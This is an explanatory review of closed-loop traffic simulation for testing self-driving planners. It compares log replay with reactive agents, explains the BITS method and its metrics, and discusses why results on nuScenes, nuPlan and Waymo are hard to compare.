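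Under this scoring, extra collisions lower a simulator's score. If a vehicle crashes in 8 of 32 rollouts and the real one didn't crash, the simulator gave the real outcome a probability of 24/32, or 0.75, instead of 1. *RiskFlow* and *CCFM* treat a higher collision rate as a success, so a generator that did well in either paper would lose points in the Waymo challenge for the same behaviour.

The number of rollouts is also a practical obstacle. *RiskFlow* reports that CTG++, an older method, took 30 hours to simulate 100 nuScenes scenes on a single graphics card. At that rate, 32 rollouts of every Waymo test scenario would take about 50 years on the same card.

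### Which results can be compared

For ordinary traffic, at least some researchers have moved to Waymo. Three of the four people who wrote *BITS* later worked with Zhang, Karkus and colleagues on *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, whose method topped the Waymo leaderboard when they submitted it. They did not need nuScenes, since Waymo offered more data and a public ranking.

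Papers on dangerous traffic vary more in their choice of dataset. *RiskFlow* uses nuScenes, and *CCFM* uses nuScenes and nuPlan. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) trains its generator on 200,000 Waymo scenarios and runs closed-loop tests on 500 from the validation set. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses nuPlan and its built-in simulator to create sudden braking and aggressive cut-ins on fast roads.

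A method's collision rate on one of these datasets is a poor guide to its rate on another. Li, Liang and colleagues trained their generator, CCFM, on nuScenes alone, then ran it for 8 seconds per scene against the same rule-based driver on both datasets. The chosen attacker hit the ego vehicle in 46.4% of scenes on nuScenes and 83.1% on nuPlan. A rival method that scored 60% on nuPlan would look better than CCFM if compared with its nuScenes rate, but would be well below CCFM's rate on nuPlan.

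Using the same dataset and toolkit doesn't solve the problem either. In *CCFM*, CCDiff has a collision rate of 4.0% on nuScenes. In *RiskFlow*, its rate must be about 46% when the generator controls five vehicles, because its controllability score, which is a rescaled collision rate, is the same as that of RiskFlow, whose collision rate is 46%. The rates differ partly because *RiskFlow* counts collisions between any two vehicles, while *CCFM* counts only those between the ego vehicle and its attacker. The papers' other settings differ too, so one figure can't be converted into the other.

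Waymo's scores are more uniform, but Waymo has changed how it calculates them. It keeps a separate leaderboard, *Sim Agents (v0)*, for results from before 5 December 2023, when it improved its detection of collisions and off-road driving. The 2025 version added the red-light feature and restricted time to collision to vehicles. Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. A score from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore measure different things, even for the same model.

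The safest comparisons are between methods that one team ran on the same scenes and measured in the same way. Li, Liang and colleagues did this on two datasets for their generator, CCFM, and an earlier one, SAFE-SIM. SAFE-SIM's collision rate was 25.8% on nuScenes and 42.1% on nuPlan, and CCFM's was nearly twice as high on both. The ranking was therefore the same on both datasets, although the rates differed.

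## What goes wrong when recorded traffic is simply replayed?

A log shows how people drove around the car that recorded it. The driver behind kept a certain distance from that car, and a driver at a side road pulled out once it had passed. Log replay repeats these movements whatever the tested car does. If the recording car took path e, the log is one sample from p(traffic | e), the distribution of what other drivers might do around a car on that path. If the tested car takes a different path e′, the test needs a sample from p(traffic | e′), but replay still supplies the one recorded around e.

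### A crash that should not have happened

Suppose that in a log the recording car and the car behind it both drive at 10 m/s, with a gap of 12 metres, and neither brakes. In the test, the planner is more cautious than the human was and brakes at 3 m/s². The replayed follower carries on at 10 m/s. After t seconds the tested car is ½ × 3 × t² metres behind its recorded position, so the follower hits it when

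½ × 3 × t² = 12, which gives t = √8, or about 2.8 seconds.

By then the tested car has slowed to 1.5 m/s, and the follower runs into it 8.5 m/s faster.

A human follower who reacted after 1 second and then braked as hard as the tested car would travel 10 metres further than it before stopping, leaving a gap of 2 metres. Any reaction time under 1.2 seconds would avoid the crash. A driver who looked at a phone for 1.5 seconds would hit the tested car in reality too, but replay produces the crash however attentive the follower was.

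A replayed car can hit the planner's car from behind even if the planner never brakes. If the planner drives at a steady 9 m/s where the human drove at 10, a car that starts 12 metres behind gains a metre every second and hits it after 12 seconds, within a 20-second scene.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often replayed traffic leads to collisions that are not the tested car's fault on nuScenes. They ran four driving systems in 55 scenes for up to 12 seconds, using camera images reconstructed from the recordings. They did each run twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with reactive vehicles, which followed their recorded paths but used the Intelligent Driver Model to brake when something blocked them. They blamed the tested car for a collision unless it was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Over 656 matched pairs of runs, collisions that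 were not the tested car's fault occurred in 195 runs with replay and 9 with reactive traffic. Under replay, 98% of these collisions were rear-end collisions and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so most did not come from emergency stops.

The figure of 9 may be too low for real traffic, because these followers always detect a slowing car within a quarter of a second. Li, Zhao and colleagues say they have not compared their reactive traffic with real driving.

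The number of runs in which the tested car was at fault for a collision rose from 113 to 139. The paper concludes that replay undercounts such collisions, but its 95% interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. Replay badly distorted the number of crashes in this experiment, but the four systems finished in the same order under both kinds of traffic.

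### A danger that replay hides

Suppose the recording car is waiting to turn left in Boston, and an oncoming car is 40 metres from the point where their paths will cross, travelling at 10 m/s. The human driver edges forward. The oncoming driver notices, slows to 5 m/s over 2 seconds and reaches the crossing point after 7 seconds. The recording car blocks that point from the third second to the fifth, so it gets through safely.

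In the test, the planner turns at the same moment but never edges forward or checks whether the oncoming car has slowed. The replayed car gives way anyway, and the tester records a safe turn. An oncoming driver who kept going at 10 m/s would have arrived after 4 seconds, when the tested car was across the lane. Repeating the test won't reveal the danger, because the recorded driver gives way every time, so even a planner that ignored oncoming traffic would pass.

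Replay can also remove a hazard. If a pedestrian steps into the road 6 seconds into a log and the tested car gets there 5 seconds later than the human driver did, the pedestrian may already be on the far pavement. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) reports this problem with recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator with hand-built streets. If the tested car departs far from the recorded expert's path, scenarios with an adversary could become useless, especially long ones.

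The best-known example of a planner fault that replay missed comes from Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*. They trained a traffic model on 1,000 hours of Lyft driving. They then used it to test a planner of their own, which they had based on a published design called ChauffeurNet and trained by behaviour cloning with some artificial disturbances added. They counted its errors under replay and under SimNet:

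| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness, such as not starting at a green light | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were false alarms of the kind described above. In others the planner was at fault because it failed to set off at a green light and the replayed car behind drove into it. A tester who discards every rear-end collision as an artefact will therefore miss some bad driving.

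Reclassified rear collisions can't account for the whole 92-case increase in passiveness. Bergamini and colleagues looked at the scenes and found that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it were stationary. It had apparently learned to move off when its neighbours did, which works in logs because cars tend to leave together when the light changes. Under replay, the neighbouring cars always leave as recorded, so the planner starts too. In SimNet they sometimes remained stationary, so the planner did not start.

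SimNet's own agents also learned by imitation and have the same fault, which makes the count of 124 hard to interpret. The planner does depend on its neighbours in a way that replay could not expose. But human drivers would often have moved off and given it the cue, so it would probably get stuck less often on a real street.

### Rule-based and learned traffic in planner tests

Testers who don't use replay have to choose a model of how the other cars react. In nuPlan, this is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Its agents don't respond to a car in the next lane that is trying to merge, and may brake too hard when it cuts in.

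In *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025), Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues replaced these agents with SMART, a learned model that won Waymo's 2024 contest for traffic simulators. They trained a small version, with 7 million parameters, on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. Every half-second, the model takes the last second of traffic as input and outputs the most probable next movement for each agent. This makes repeated runs against the same deterministic planner identical, but it also means less likely behaviour never appears.

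The paper describes a test of 14 planners, of which 13 are programs and one is the recorded human path. The ordinary test set has 1,090 scenarios, and the hard set has the 280 scenarios on which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, had scored worst. Each run lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100. The score rewards progress, comfort and a safe time to collision, but it is zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

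| Planner | Type | Ordinary, replay | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | log | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and imitation | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO | rules and imitation | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
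| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer | rules and imitation | 81 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM planner | rules | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 73 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| DTPP | rules and imitation | 64 | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 59 | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
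| UrbanDriver | imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |

On the ordinary scenarios, planners' scores fell by about 4 points on average when SMART replaced IDM. Planners trained purely by imitation lost 5.2 points, hybrids 3.3 and rule-based planners 2.0. On the hard scenarios, imitation planners lost the least, at 2.8 points, while hybrids lost 4.8 and rule-based planners 4.5. There are only two rule-based planners, so their averages are weak evidence about rule-based planners in general.

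The order of planners in Hagedorn and colleagues' table changes little, although they write that IDM traffic distorts rankings. On the ordinary set, a three-way tie for first place becomes a one-point lead for CaRL, and the only clear reversal is between two neighbours near the bottom, PDM-Open and GC-PGP. On the hard set, two more pairs of neighbours swap places, with the Diffusion Planner overtaking GameFormer and PlanTF overtaking the IDM planner.

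Replacing replay with SMART makes a bigger difference. PlanTF falls from 85 to 72, below both GameFormer and the simple IDM planner, which it had beaten by 9 points under replay. The replay scores come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change.

The recorded human path's score falls furthest of all, from 94 under replay to 76 with SMART. The path suited the traffic that was there when it was recorded, and it can't respond when a simulated driver does something else, just as replayed traffic can't respond to a planner. A lower score among learned agents therefore isn't always caused by the planner.

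In some situations, IDM traffic can also make planners look worse than they are. Many planners scored higher with SMART traffic in lane changes and some turns, apparently because the surrounding cars could now respond to their approach. The IDM planner gained 12 points in scenes where it passed through a pick-up or drop-off area.

The planners' ranking changed much more in a third test, which used 30 lane-change scenarios with added traffic. At the highest density, DTPP's score fell from 73 to 24 and its rank from second to ninth, while CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29. Only ten scenarios had this density, so a single one can shift a planner's score by up to 10 points. SMART was trained on ordinary traffic and may itself behave oddly when the road is this crowded.

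SMART resembles recorded traffic more closely than IDM. Over 8 seconds, its agents are on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. In late 2025, *nuPlan-R* also replaced IDM with learned agents in nuPlan, for much the same reasons. But these comparisons are based on what people did around the recording car, so they are weaker evidence of how people would have responded to a car that drove differently.

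Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested replayed traffic in *ReactSim-Bench* by giving the ego vehicle a new path, such as a different turn or an earlier stop, in each of 2,636 nuPlan scenarios. They chose paths that would disturb the other cars but leave them a reasonable way to avoid a crash. Replayed traffic collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenarios, which mainly confirms that the scenarios were suitable. Under replay, an average of 0.98 agents per scenario caused a collision with the ego vehicle, compared with 0.14 under SMART.

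When SMART also controlled the ego vehicle, as entrants do in the Waymo contest, the figure was 0.0125. Its agents were about eleven times as likely to hit the ego vehicle when SMART didn't control it. Some of the increase comes from the awkward paths chosen for that car. Zhang, Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to imitation, which gives a model little exposure to an ego vehicle that leaves its recorded path. They also found that replanning more often generally helped, up to a point. Wayformer's realism improved when it replanned less often, but Wayformer also controlled the ego vehicle, so it had no independent car to respond to.

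Poorly modelled reactive agents can collide even more often than replayed ones. In *MIXSIM*, Suo, Wong and colleagues made the tested car brake unexpectedly in simulated motorway scenes. With replay, 2.9% of agents collided. The rate was 4.7% for agents that learned by behaviour cloning and kept to their recorded paths, and 1.3% for the MIXSIM agents, which received a route but could choose their own path along it.

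### How long replay stays usable

Replayed traffic stays exact as long as the tested car drives as the human did, whereas learned traffic starts to drift from the recording immediately. In Bergamini and colleagues' experiments, SimNet's agents were on average 3 metres from their recorded positions after 5 seconds, even though the tested car followed the recording perfectly.

Replayed tests are also easy to repeat, and a traffic model's faults can't affect the planner's score. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, chose replay for their tests for these reasons, although they train their model partly among reactive agents. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner that trains entirely among replayed traffic. The planner's reward depends on how close it stays to the human driver's path, which remains a sensible target only if the other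 cars do what they did around the human.

Whether traffic is replayed or reactive may matter less in short tests. *NAVSIM* (2024) compares scores from brief, non-reactive tests with closed-loop scores in nuPlan. The scores agreed better when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds than when they lasted 15, partly because the two tests were then the same length. Replacing replayed vehicles with IDM agents in the closed-loop runs barely changed the agreement.

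*AETHER* comes closest to a measured limit on nuScenes. It treats a simulation step as unreliable when the tested car is 2 or 3 metres to one side of its recorded path, depending on the driving system, or points more than 10 degrees away from it. Between 35% and 68% of runs crossed this limit, typically after 2.0 to 3.3 seconds. The sideways limit depends on how well a driving system could still recognise objects in the reconstructed camera images, so it doesn't show when the traffic stops being believable. Neither the sideways limit nor the angle limit accounts for how far the car is ahead of or behind its recorded position, so both would miss the braking example, where the tested car stays in its lane, pointing straight ahead, until the follower hits it.

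Nobody seems to have measured a similar limit for the traffic, and no single limit would suit every scene. A car with 12 metres of clear road behind it can fall 3 metres behind its recorded position without much consequence. At a traffic light, the car behind may be only 2 metres away. If that car set off at 2 m/s² in the log at the same moment as the recording car, it covers the 2 metres in 1.4 seconds, so it hits the planner's car if the planner starts 1.5 seconds late.

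### A few controlled cars among replayed ones

In many experiments on nuScenes, a model controls a few agents and the rest follow the log. CCDiff, which both *RiskFlow* and *CCFM* use for comparison, is one example. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation*, give each agent i a switch ρᵢ. The model drives the agent if ρᵢ = 1, and the agent keeps its behaviour from the dataset if ρᵢ = 0. CCDiff ranks the agents by how much they matter to the interaction and controls those at the top, up to a chosen limit. The aim is to create danger without making every car in the scene drive strangely.

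Unreliable labels are another reason to replay some vehicles and let a model control the rest. In tests on the Argoverse 2 dataset, Suo and colleagues replay the vehicles whose tracks are noisy or incomplete, because those tracks would give a model a poor starting point.

Mixing replayed and controlled cars makes the replay problem more widespread, because any controlled car can depart from the log and the replayed cars won't react. Suppose a generator slows one car to create a near miss with a vehicle turning in front of it. A replayed car following 12 metres behind at the same speed will hit the slowed car after 2.8 seconds, just as it would have hit the tested car. The scenario collision rate counts collisions between any pair of agents, so this scene counts as a success for the generator even if the near miss never happened.

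Replayed cars also react to things that are no longer there. If a recorded driver braked for a car that the model has sent down another street, the replayed car still brakes. A controlled car behind it must then respond to braking that no real driver would have done in that situation.

Replayed vehicles can also artificially improve a model's realism score, because they follow their recorded paths exactly and add no error to the average. If a model controls 5 of 20 vehicles and each of the 5 ends up 4 metres from its recorded position, the average error is 4 metres over those 5 but 1 metre over all 20.

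Letting replayed cars react when they have to can reduce these artefacts. *LimSim* (2023) describes a simulator that takes control of a vehicle when the ego vehicle gets in its way, then steers it back to its recorded path once the two have separated. The cars in *AETHER* always keep to their recorded paths, but brake when blocked. Any two cars ignore each other while both are within a metre of their recorded positions, because the Intelligent Driver Model would otherwise force them further apart than the real drivers were.

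A car that has waited is behind its recorded position, however, and *AETHER* lets it drive up to 3 m/s faster than its recorded speed to catch up. If it lost 30 metres while waiting, it needs about 8 seconds at the higher speed to reduce the gap to 6 metres, after which it gradually slows to its recorded speed. On a street where the human drove at 10 m/s, the simulated car would therefore drive at 13 m/s for two-thirds of a 12-second run. It also can't swerve round an obstacle, which Suo and colleagues identify as a weakness of any agent tied to its recorded path.

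During training, Yadav and Meisen let a model drive a random subset of the surrounding vehicles and replayed the others. They report that this balanced quick reactions and long-term stability better than making every vehicle reactive. With closed-loop training, their model's collision rate on nuScenes was up to 27% lower than with open-loop training. But they measured collisions among replayed traffic, which may favour a model that trained partly among replayed cars.

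## How is a recorded scene made interactive, and how well is ordinary traffic reproduced?

An interactive simulation starts from a recording, which supplies the map, the vehicles' positions at one moment and a second or more of their earlier motion. A model then moves the vehicles, and the rest of the recording is used only for comparison. Many nuScenes experiments use two open programs from Nvidia's research group, trajdata to read the dataset and TBSIM to run the simulation. TBSIM is the toolkit that Xu and colleagues released with BITS.

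### From a validation scene to moving traffic

Ivanovic and colleagues built trajdata to convert every dataset into the same table of positions, speeds, accelerations, headings and sizes. By default, it interpolates linearly between the nuScenes labels, which are half a second apart, and calculates missing speeds from changes in position. Users can replace both defaults with smoother methods. According to its documentation, the nuScenes "train" split has 500 scenes because it follows the motion-prediction challenge, which sets aside 200 of the 700 training scenes for tuning. A simulator trained on "the training split" may therefore have learned from either 500 or 700 scenes.

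To start a simulation, a researcher picks a scene and a moment in it. The "reset" command puts the vehicles at their recorded positions and returns the information available to the model. The "step" command takes a new position and heading for each vehicle, moves the vehicles and returns the updated situation. Any program can supply the new positions. In the simplest example in the documentation, each vehicle's next position is its current one, so the traffic stands still. A longer example supplies the recorded positions, which is called log replay.

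BITS receives the situation around each vehicle as a square image of 224 by 224 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, the image covers 112 metres on each side. Seven layers show lanes, road segments, the drivable area, road dividers, lane dividers, crossings and pavements. Further layers show every vehicle as a filled rectangle, with one layer for each tenth of a second of the past second. At this resolution, a car moving at 1 m/s shifts only two pixels in the whole second, which makes it hard to tell from a parked one. The ten past positions also contain less information than ten measurements would, because nuScenes has only two or three labels for each vehicle in that time and trajdata interpolates the rest.

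The model responds with a plan, which is a list of actions. A unicycle model, which treats a car as a point that moves in the direction it faces, converts the actions into positions. In BITS the actions are speeds and changes of heading. Other simulators use an acceleration a and a turning rate ω. With position (x, y), speed v, heading θ and a step of length Δt, the next state is then

x′ = x + v cos θ Δt
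y′ = y + v sin θ Δt
v′ = v + a Δt
θ′ = θ + ω Δt

Suppose the unicycle model is applied to a car that is moving at 8 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² and turning at 0.1 radians per second. After five steps of 0.1 seconds, the car has travelled 3.8 metres, slowed to 7 m/s and turned by about 3 degrees. The model doesn't need the car's wheelbase, which nuScenes doesn't provide. But without added limits, a stationary car could spin on the spot. Xu and colleagues add constraints on the motion and leave more realistic vehicle models to later work.

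A BITS plan covers 2 seconds, or 20 steps. The simulator carries out the first five steps and discards the rest. It then adds the new positions to each vehicle's history, redraws the images and runs the model again to get a new plan. Because it replans every 0.5 seconds, a 10-second rollout has 20 planning cycles, or 400 plans if the model controls 20 vehicles.

All the vehicles can run copies of one model, as they do in the BITS experiments. According to the toolkit's documentation, NVlabs' *Traffic Behavior Simulation (tbsim)*, users can also give the ego vehicle its own policy and have BITS drive the other vehicles. Users can then test a driving system in the same loop.

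### Same toolkit, different tests

Two research groups can both run TBSIM on nuScenes and still carry out quite different tests. These are the settings of BITS and of two later methods for generating dangerous traffic:

| | BITS | CCDiff | RiskFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 1 s | 3 s | 31 steps, about 3 s |
| Length of a plan | 2 s | at least 5 s | 5.2 s |
| Replanning interval | 0.5 s | 0.5 s, then 1 to 5 s | 0.5 s, then 1 to 5 s |
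| Length of a rollout | 20 s | 10 s | not given in the list of settings |
| Vehicles the model controls | all | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 or all | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 |
| Validation scenes | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even in the last row, the scenes may differ, because Xu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each drew 100 of the 150 validation scenes at random.

The number of controlled vehicles can change which simulator scores higher on realism. When Lin and colleagues compared CCDiff with older simulators, SimNet had a higher realism score than BITS with two controlled vehicles (0.93 against 0.81) but a slightly lower one when all vehicles were controlled (0.61 against 0.65). They were trying to provoke collisions, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic.

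Lin and colleagues use "long horizon" to mean a longer wait between plans, not a longer rollout. Their rollouts still last 10 seconds, so with a 5-second interval the simulator plans only twice. All six methods they tested had lower realism scores with a 5-second interval than with a 1-second interval, which is unsurprising given so few chances to react.

Li, Liang and colleagues, who built CCFM, tested an earlier method, SAFE-SIM, with the rollout length (the "horizon") extended from 8 to 20 seconds. SAFE-SIM's collision rate hardly changed (25.8% to 26.1%), but its off-road rate rose from 5.0% to 11.4%. A nuScenes scene lasts only 20 seconds, so a 20-second rollout that starts after a second of history has no recorded path to compare with in its final second.

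### How BITS works

BITS stands for Bi-level Imitation for Traffic Simulation. The two levels are deciding where to go in the next 2 seconds and working out how to get there.

The first network predicts the car's destination. It outputs a grid the same size as the input image, giving the probability that the car will be in each half-metre cell 2 seconds later. It also predicts the car's heading and a small correction to its position within the cell. Xu and colleagues train the network as a classifier that chooses among about 50,000 cells, one of which is correct for each recorded car.

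The grid is useful where drivers make different choices. Suppose half the recorded drivers at a junction bear left and the others go straight on, and after 2 seconds the two groups are 8 metres apart. A network trained to output a single position and minimise squared error will learn the average, 4 metres from either group, which could be on a traffic island. The grid can instead have one peak on each road, and the simulator draws a goal from one or the other.

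A second network receives the goal and outputs the speeds and changes of heading needed to reach it. This network is deterministic because much less uncertainty remains once the goal is fixed. During training, the unicycle model converts the network's actions into a path, and the error is the squared distance from the recorded path. Driving to a point 15 metres ahead is much the same task at every junction, so the network can reuse what it learned elsewhere. This is the main reason to expect the method to work with only a few hours of data.

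Neither network has seen many mistakes, since the recorded drivers made so few. Xu and colleagues therefore add a planning step. The simulator draws 50 candidate plans for each car, and a third network predicts one future path for each nearby vehicle. The simulator then calculates a cost for each plan:

cost = 10 × collision term + 1 × off-road term

The collision term grows as the car gets close to a neighbour's predicted position, and the off-road term grows with distance from the drivable area. The car follows the plan with the lowest total penalty. Both terms are almost zero in normal driving, so this step is meant to change the car's behaviour only when it is about to crash or leave the drivable area. Even if all 50 plans end in a crash, the car still follows the one with the lowest penalty.

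Every car does this separately. If two cars approach a gap that is wide enough for one, each may predict that the other will wait, and both will go. Real drivers make this mistake too, but they usually notice it more than half a second before contact. Because the cars act independently, researchers can put BITS cars in the same scene as replayed or rule-based ones. A model that coordinates all the cars at once would need control of the whole scene.

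Planning further ahead made BITS worse. Xu and colleagues retrained all three networks for different plan lengths on the Lyft data. The share of vehicles that failed was 9% with 1-second plans, 10% with 2 seconds, 24% with 5 seconds and 32% with 8 seconds. They attributed the increase to wrong predictions of what the neighbours would do. With shorter plans, however, the cars braked and accelerated more often.

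### The four measures

The failure rate is the share of vehicles in a scene that collide or spend more than a second off the road, averaged over scenes. If two of 20 vehicles collide with each other and a third drives across a pavement for 2 seconds, the rate for that scene is 15%. Other researchers count differently. For example, Rahmani and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of simulated episodes that contain any collision, which would be 100% for this scene.

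Coverage measures how much of the map the vehicles use. Xu and colleagues run each scene five times from the same start, divide the map into 2-by-2-metre squares, and count those where vehicles spent more than a minimum time in any run.

Diversity measures how much the five runs differ. For each run, the software makes a map ρ of where vehicles spent their time, scaled so that the total is 1. It then calculates the Wasserstein distance between every two maps, which is the average distance that one would have to shift the contents of the first map to turn it into the second. With n runs,

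diversity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ W(ρᵢ, ρⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

If a scene contains one car that turns left in three of five runs and goes straight on in the other two, six of the ten pairs of runs differ. If the two routes are 20 metres apart on this measure, diversity is 6 × 20 / 10 = 12. Adding nine parked cars lowers this to about 1.2, because only a tenth of the map's contents now moves. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful variety from errors, since a car that leaves the road at a different place each time raises diversity too.

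The last measure is a learned likelihood. Xu and colleagues train a separate network on the logs to predict where each vehicle will be over the next 2 seconds, then score simulated paths by the probability the network assigns them. To check that the score is sensitive to bad driving, they added increasing random wobble to recorded paths, and the score fell steadily.

### What BITS achieved in 2022

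For the nuScenes test, Xu and colleagues simulated 20 seconds of traffic in each of the 100 scenes, at ten steps a second. They compared BITS with several older models, giving them all the same image input and the same kind of image-processing network.

SimNet, the traffic model that Bergamini and colleagues built on Lyft data, is plain behaviour cloning. It outputs one plan, so it produces the same rollout every time. TrafficSim, from 2021, draws a random code from a bell curve and converts it into a plan, so different codes give different plans. The original controls all the vehicles together so that they can avoid one another. Xu and colleagues changed it to control each vehicle separately and removed the part of its training that kept the vehicles' plans consistent. Their result for TrafficSim is therefore a poor guide to the original, particularly on collisions. TPP is the simulator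 adapted from a motion-prediction model.

| Method | Failed | Collided | Off road over 1 s | Coverage | Diversity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNet | 24.6% | 15.8% | 12.0% | 395 | 0 | 0.167 |
| TrafficSim, adapted | 27.1% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 861 | 4.3 | 0.176 |
| TrafficSim with planning step | 26.0% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 934 | 4.4 | – |
| TPP | 49.8% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 489 | 7.1 | 0.155 |
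| TPP with planning step | 9.8% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 661 | 7.7 | – |
| BITS without planning step | 14.7% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 888 | 6.4 | – |
| BITS | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 1,123 | 8.4 | 0.276 |

Without its planning step, BITS collides nearly as often as SimNet (13.8% against 15.8%) but leaves the road a tenth as often. So choosing goals separately seems mostly to keep cars on the road, perhaps because it avoids the averaging problem. Adding the planning step cuts collisions by more than half.

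The planning step also cuts TPP's failure rate from 49.8% to 9.8%, which is lower than BITS's rate without the step. It hardly helps TrafficSim, and SocialGAN, another model in the comparison, fails for about 71% of vehicles with or without it. Xu and colleagues explain that choosing among 50 plans doesn't help if the plans are all alike or all bad.

The failure rate is weak evidence of realism because it counts collisions and road departures, and the planning step minimises both. Building this into a simulator is reasonable, since real drivers also avoid them, but a low failure rate then mainly confirms that the step works. BITS even fails less often than the recorded tracks (12.0%), whose boxes are imprecise. Even a collision rate of 5.7% means slightly more than one colliding vehicle every 20 seconds in a scene with 20 vehicles.

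On nuScenes, BITS has a likelihood score of 0.276, almost exactly the 0.275 of the recorded tracks and far ahead of its rivals. However, the score may favour BITS, because the network that calculates it has a similar design to BITS's own goal network and learned from the same kind of logs. Xu and colleagues say that the choice of model probably biases the measure. On the Lyft data BITS has no advantage, scoring 0.131 to TPP's 0.135.

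Xu and colleagues compared the distribution of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in simulated driving with the distribution in the logs. On nuScenes, TPP came closest to the logs, with a difference of 4.6, although half its vehicles failed. The difference was 13.2 for BITS and 18.6 for SimNet. SimNet and BITS matched the logged speeds about equally well. A simulator can evidently drive about as smoothly as people do and still crash often, while one that avoids crashes can drive less smoothly.

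BITS also strays further from the log with the planning step than without it, averaging 8.4 metres rather than 6.7. Xu and colleagues don't treat this distance as a measure of realism, since a car that turns left where the real one went straight may be driving well. But the planning step selects plans with low cost-function values, regardless of how probable the plans were, so it may pick unusual ones. That would help explain why coverage and diversity rise when the step is used.

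BITS simulates only vehicles, which is a serious gap in city scenes. Xu and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists for future work. They also didn't check whether cars obey traffic lights or keep to the correct side of the road, so a car that drove on the wrong side for 20 seconds would count as a success if it hit nothing.

nuScenes can't easily fill the gap in traffic rules, because it has no light colours. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* shows what more recent tests of ordinary traffic include. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) extends Waymo's evaluation software to count cars that sit still at a green light as well as cars that run a red one. *WorldOcc* (2026), a simulator that represents a street by which parts of the space are occupied, uses nuPlan for its traffic-rule tests.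 The version of nuScenes on which it otherwise relies has no lane boundaries either.

### Ordinary traffic since BITS

BITS is four years old, and later work on nuScenes has mostly focused on dangerous traffic. Some newer results cover ordinary driving, but none repeats the BITS test closely enough to show how much has improved.

*Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation* (Xiao, Erden and Wang, 2025) compresses driving paths into short codes and trains a generator to produce new codes. The generator then receives a penalty of −1 for any path that comes too close to another vehicle or leaves the drivable area. The paper reports a collision rate of 0.226 and an off-road rate of 0.136, the lowest among the methods compared, including SimNet, TrafficSim and BITS.

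The collision rate of 0.226 from Xiao and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 5.7% that Xu and colleagues reported for BITS in 2022, although it is about four times as high. Xiao and colleagues count the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle's path fails, while Xu and colleagues count the share of all vehicles. The ego vehicle is usually driving, but many of the other vehicles in a nuScenes scene are parked and have little chance of hitting anything.

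As with BITS, Xiao and colleagues trained their method to avoid the failures that they later counted. Such training can make other things worse. In motorway experiments by Bitzer and colleagues, one of the best models had 0.39% of its agents collide and 0.59% leave the road. Adding a collision penalty to its training reduced the share that collided to 0.17% but raised the share that left the road to 2.28%. Xiao and colleagues penalise both failures, which should prevent this trade-off, and they also measure how closely acceleration and jerk match the logs.

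Yadav and Meisen provide the clearest recent figures, for a single car that their model drives for 6 seconds among replayed traffic. They trained one version in the open loop and another partly on its own rollouts, then varied the replanning interval. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which the car collided:

| Replanning interval | 6 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
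| Open-loop training | 2.98 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| Closed-loop training | 2.91 | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 3.10 |

With a 6-second replanning interval, the car follows its first plan to the end. Replanning more often helps at first, because the car can respond to what other road users have done. At shorter intervals, the model's own errors outweigh this benefit, and both versions do worst at half a second, the usual interval in TBSIM experiments. Closed-loop training shortens the best interval from 2 seconds to 1. The car's distance from its recorded path was the same under both kinds of training, so the safer version did not become safer by straying further from that path.

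Even the best collision rate, 2% of six-second stretches, is far worse than a human driver's, since it amounts to a crash every five minutes. Some of these collisions probably happened because replayed cars couldn't brake, so the model may drive better than this.

Yadav and Meisen chose nuScenes because they needed the recorded future of every surrounding vehicle, and they write that the dataset includes it for the test set too. The official test labels are withheld, so they presumably mean the prediction challenge's test set, which consists of the 150 validation scenes.

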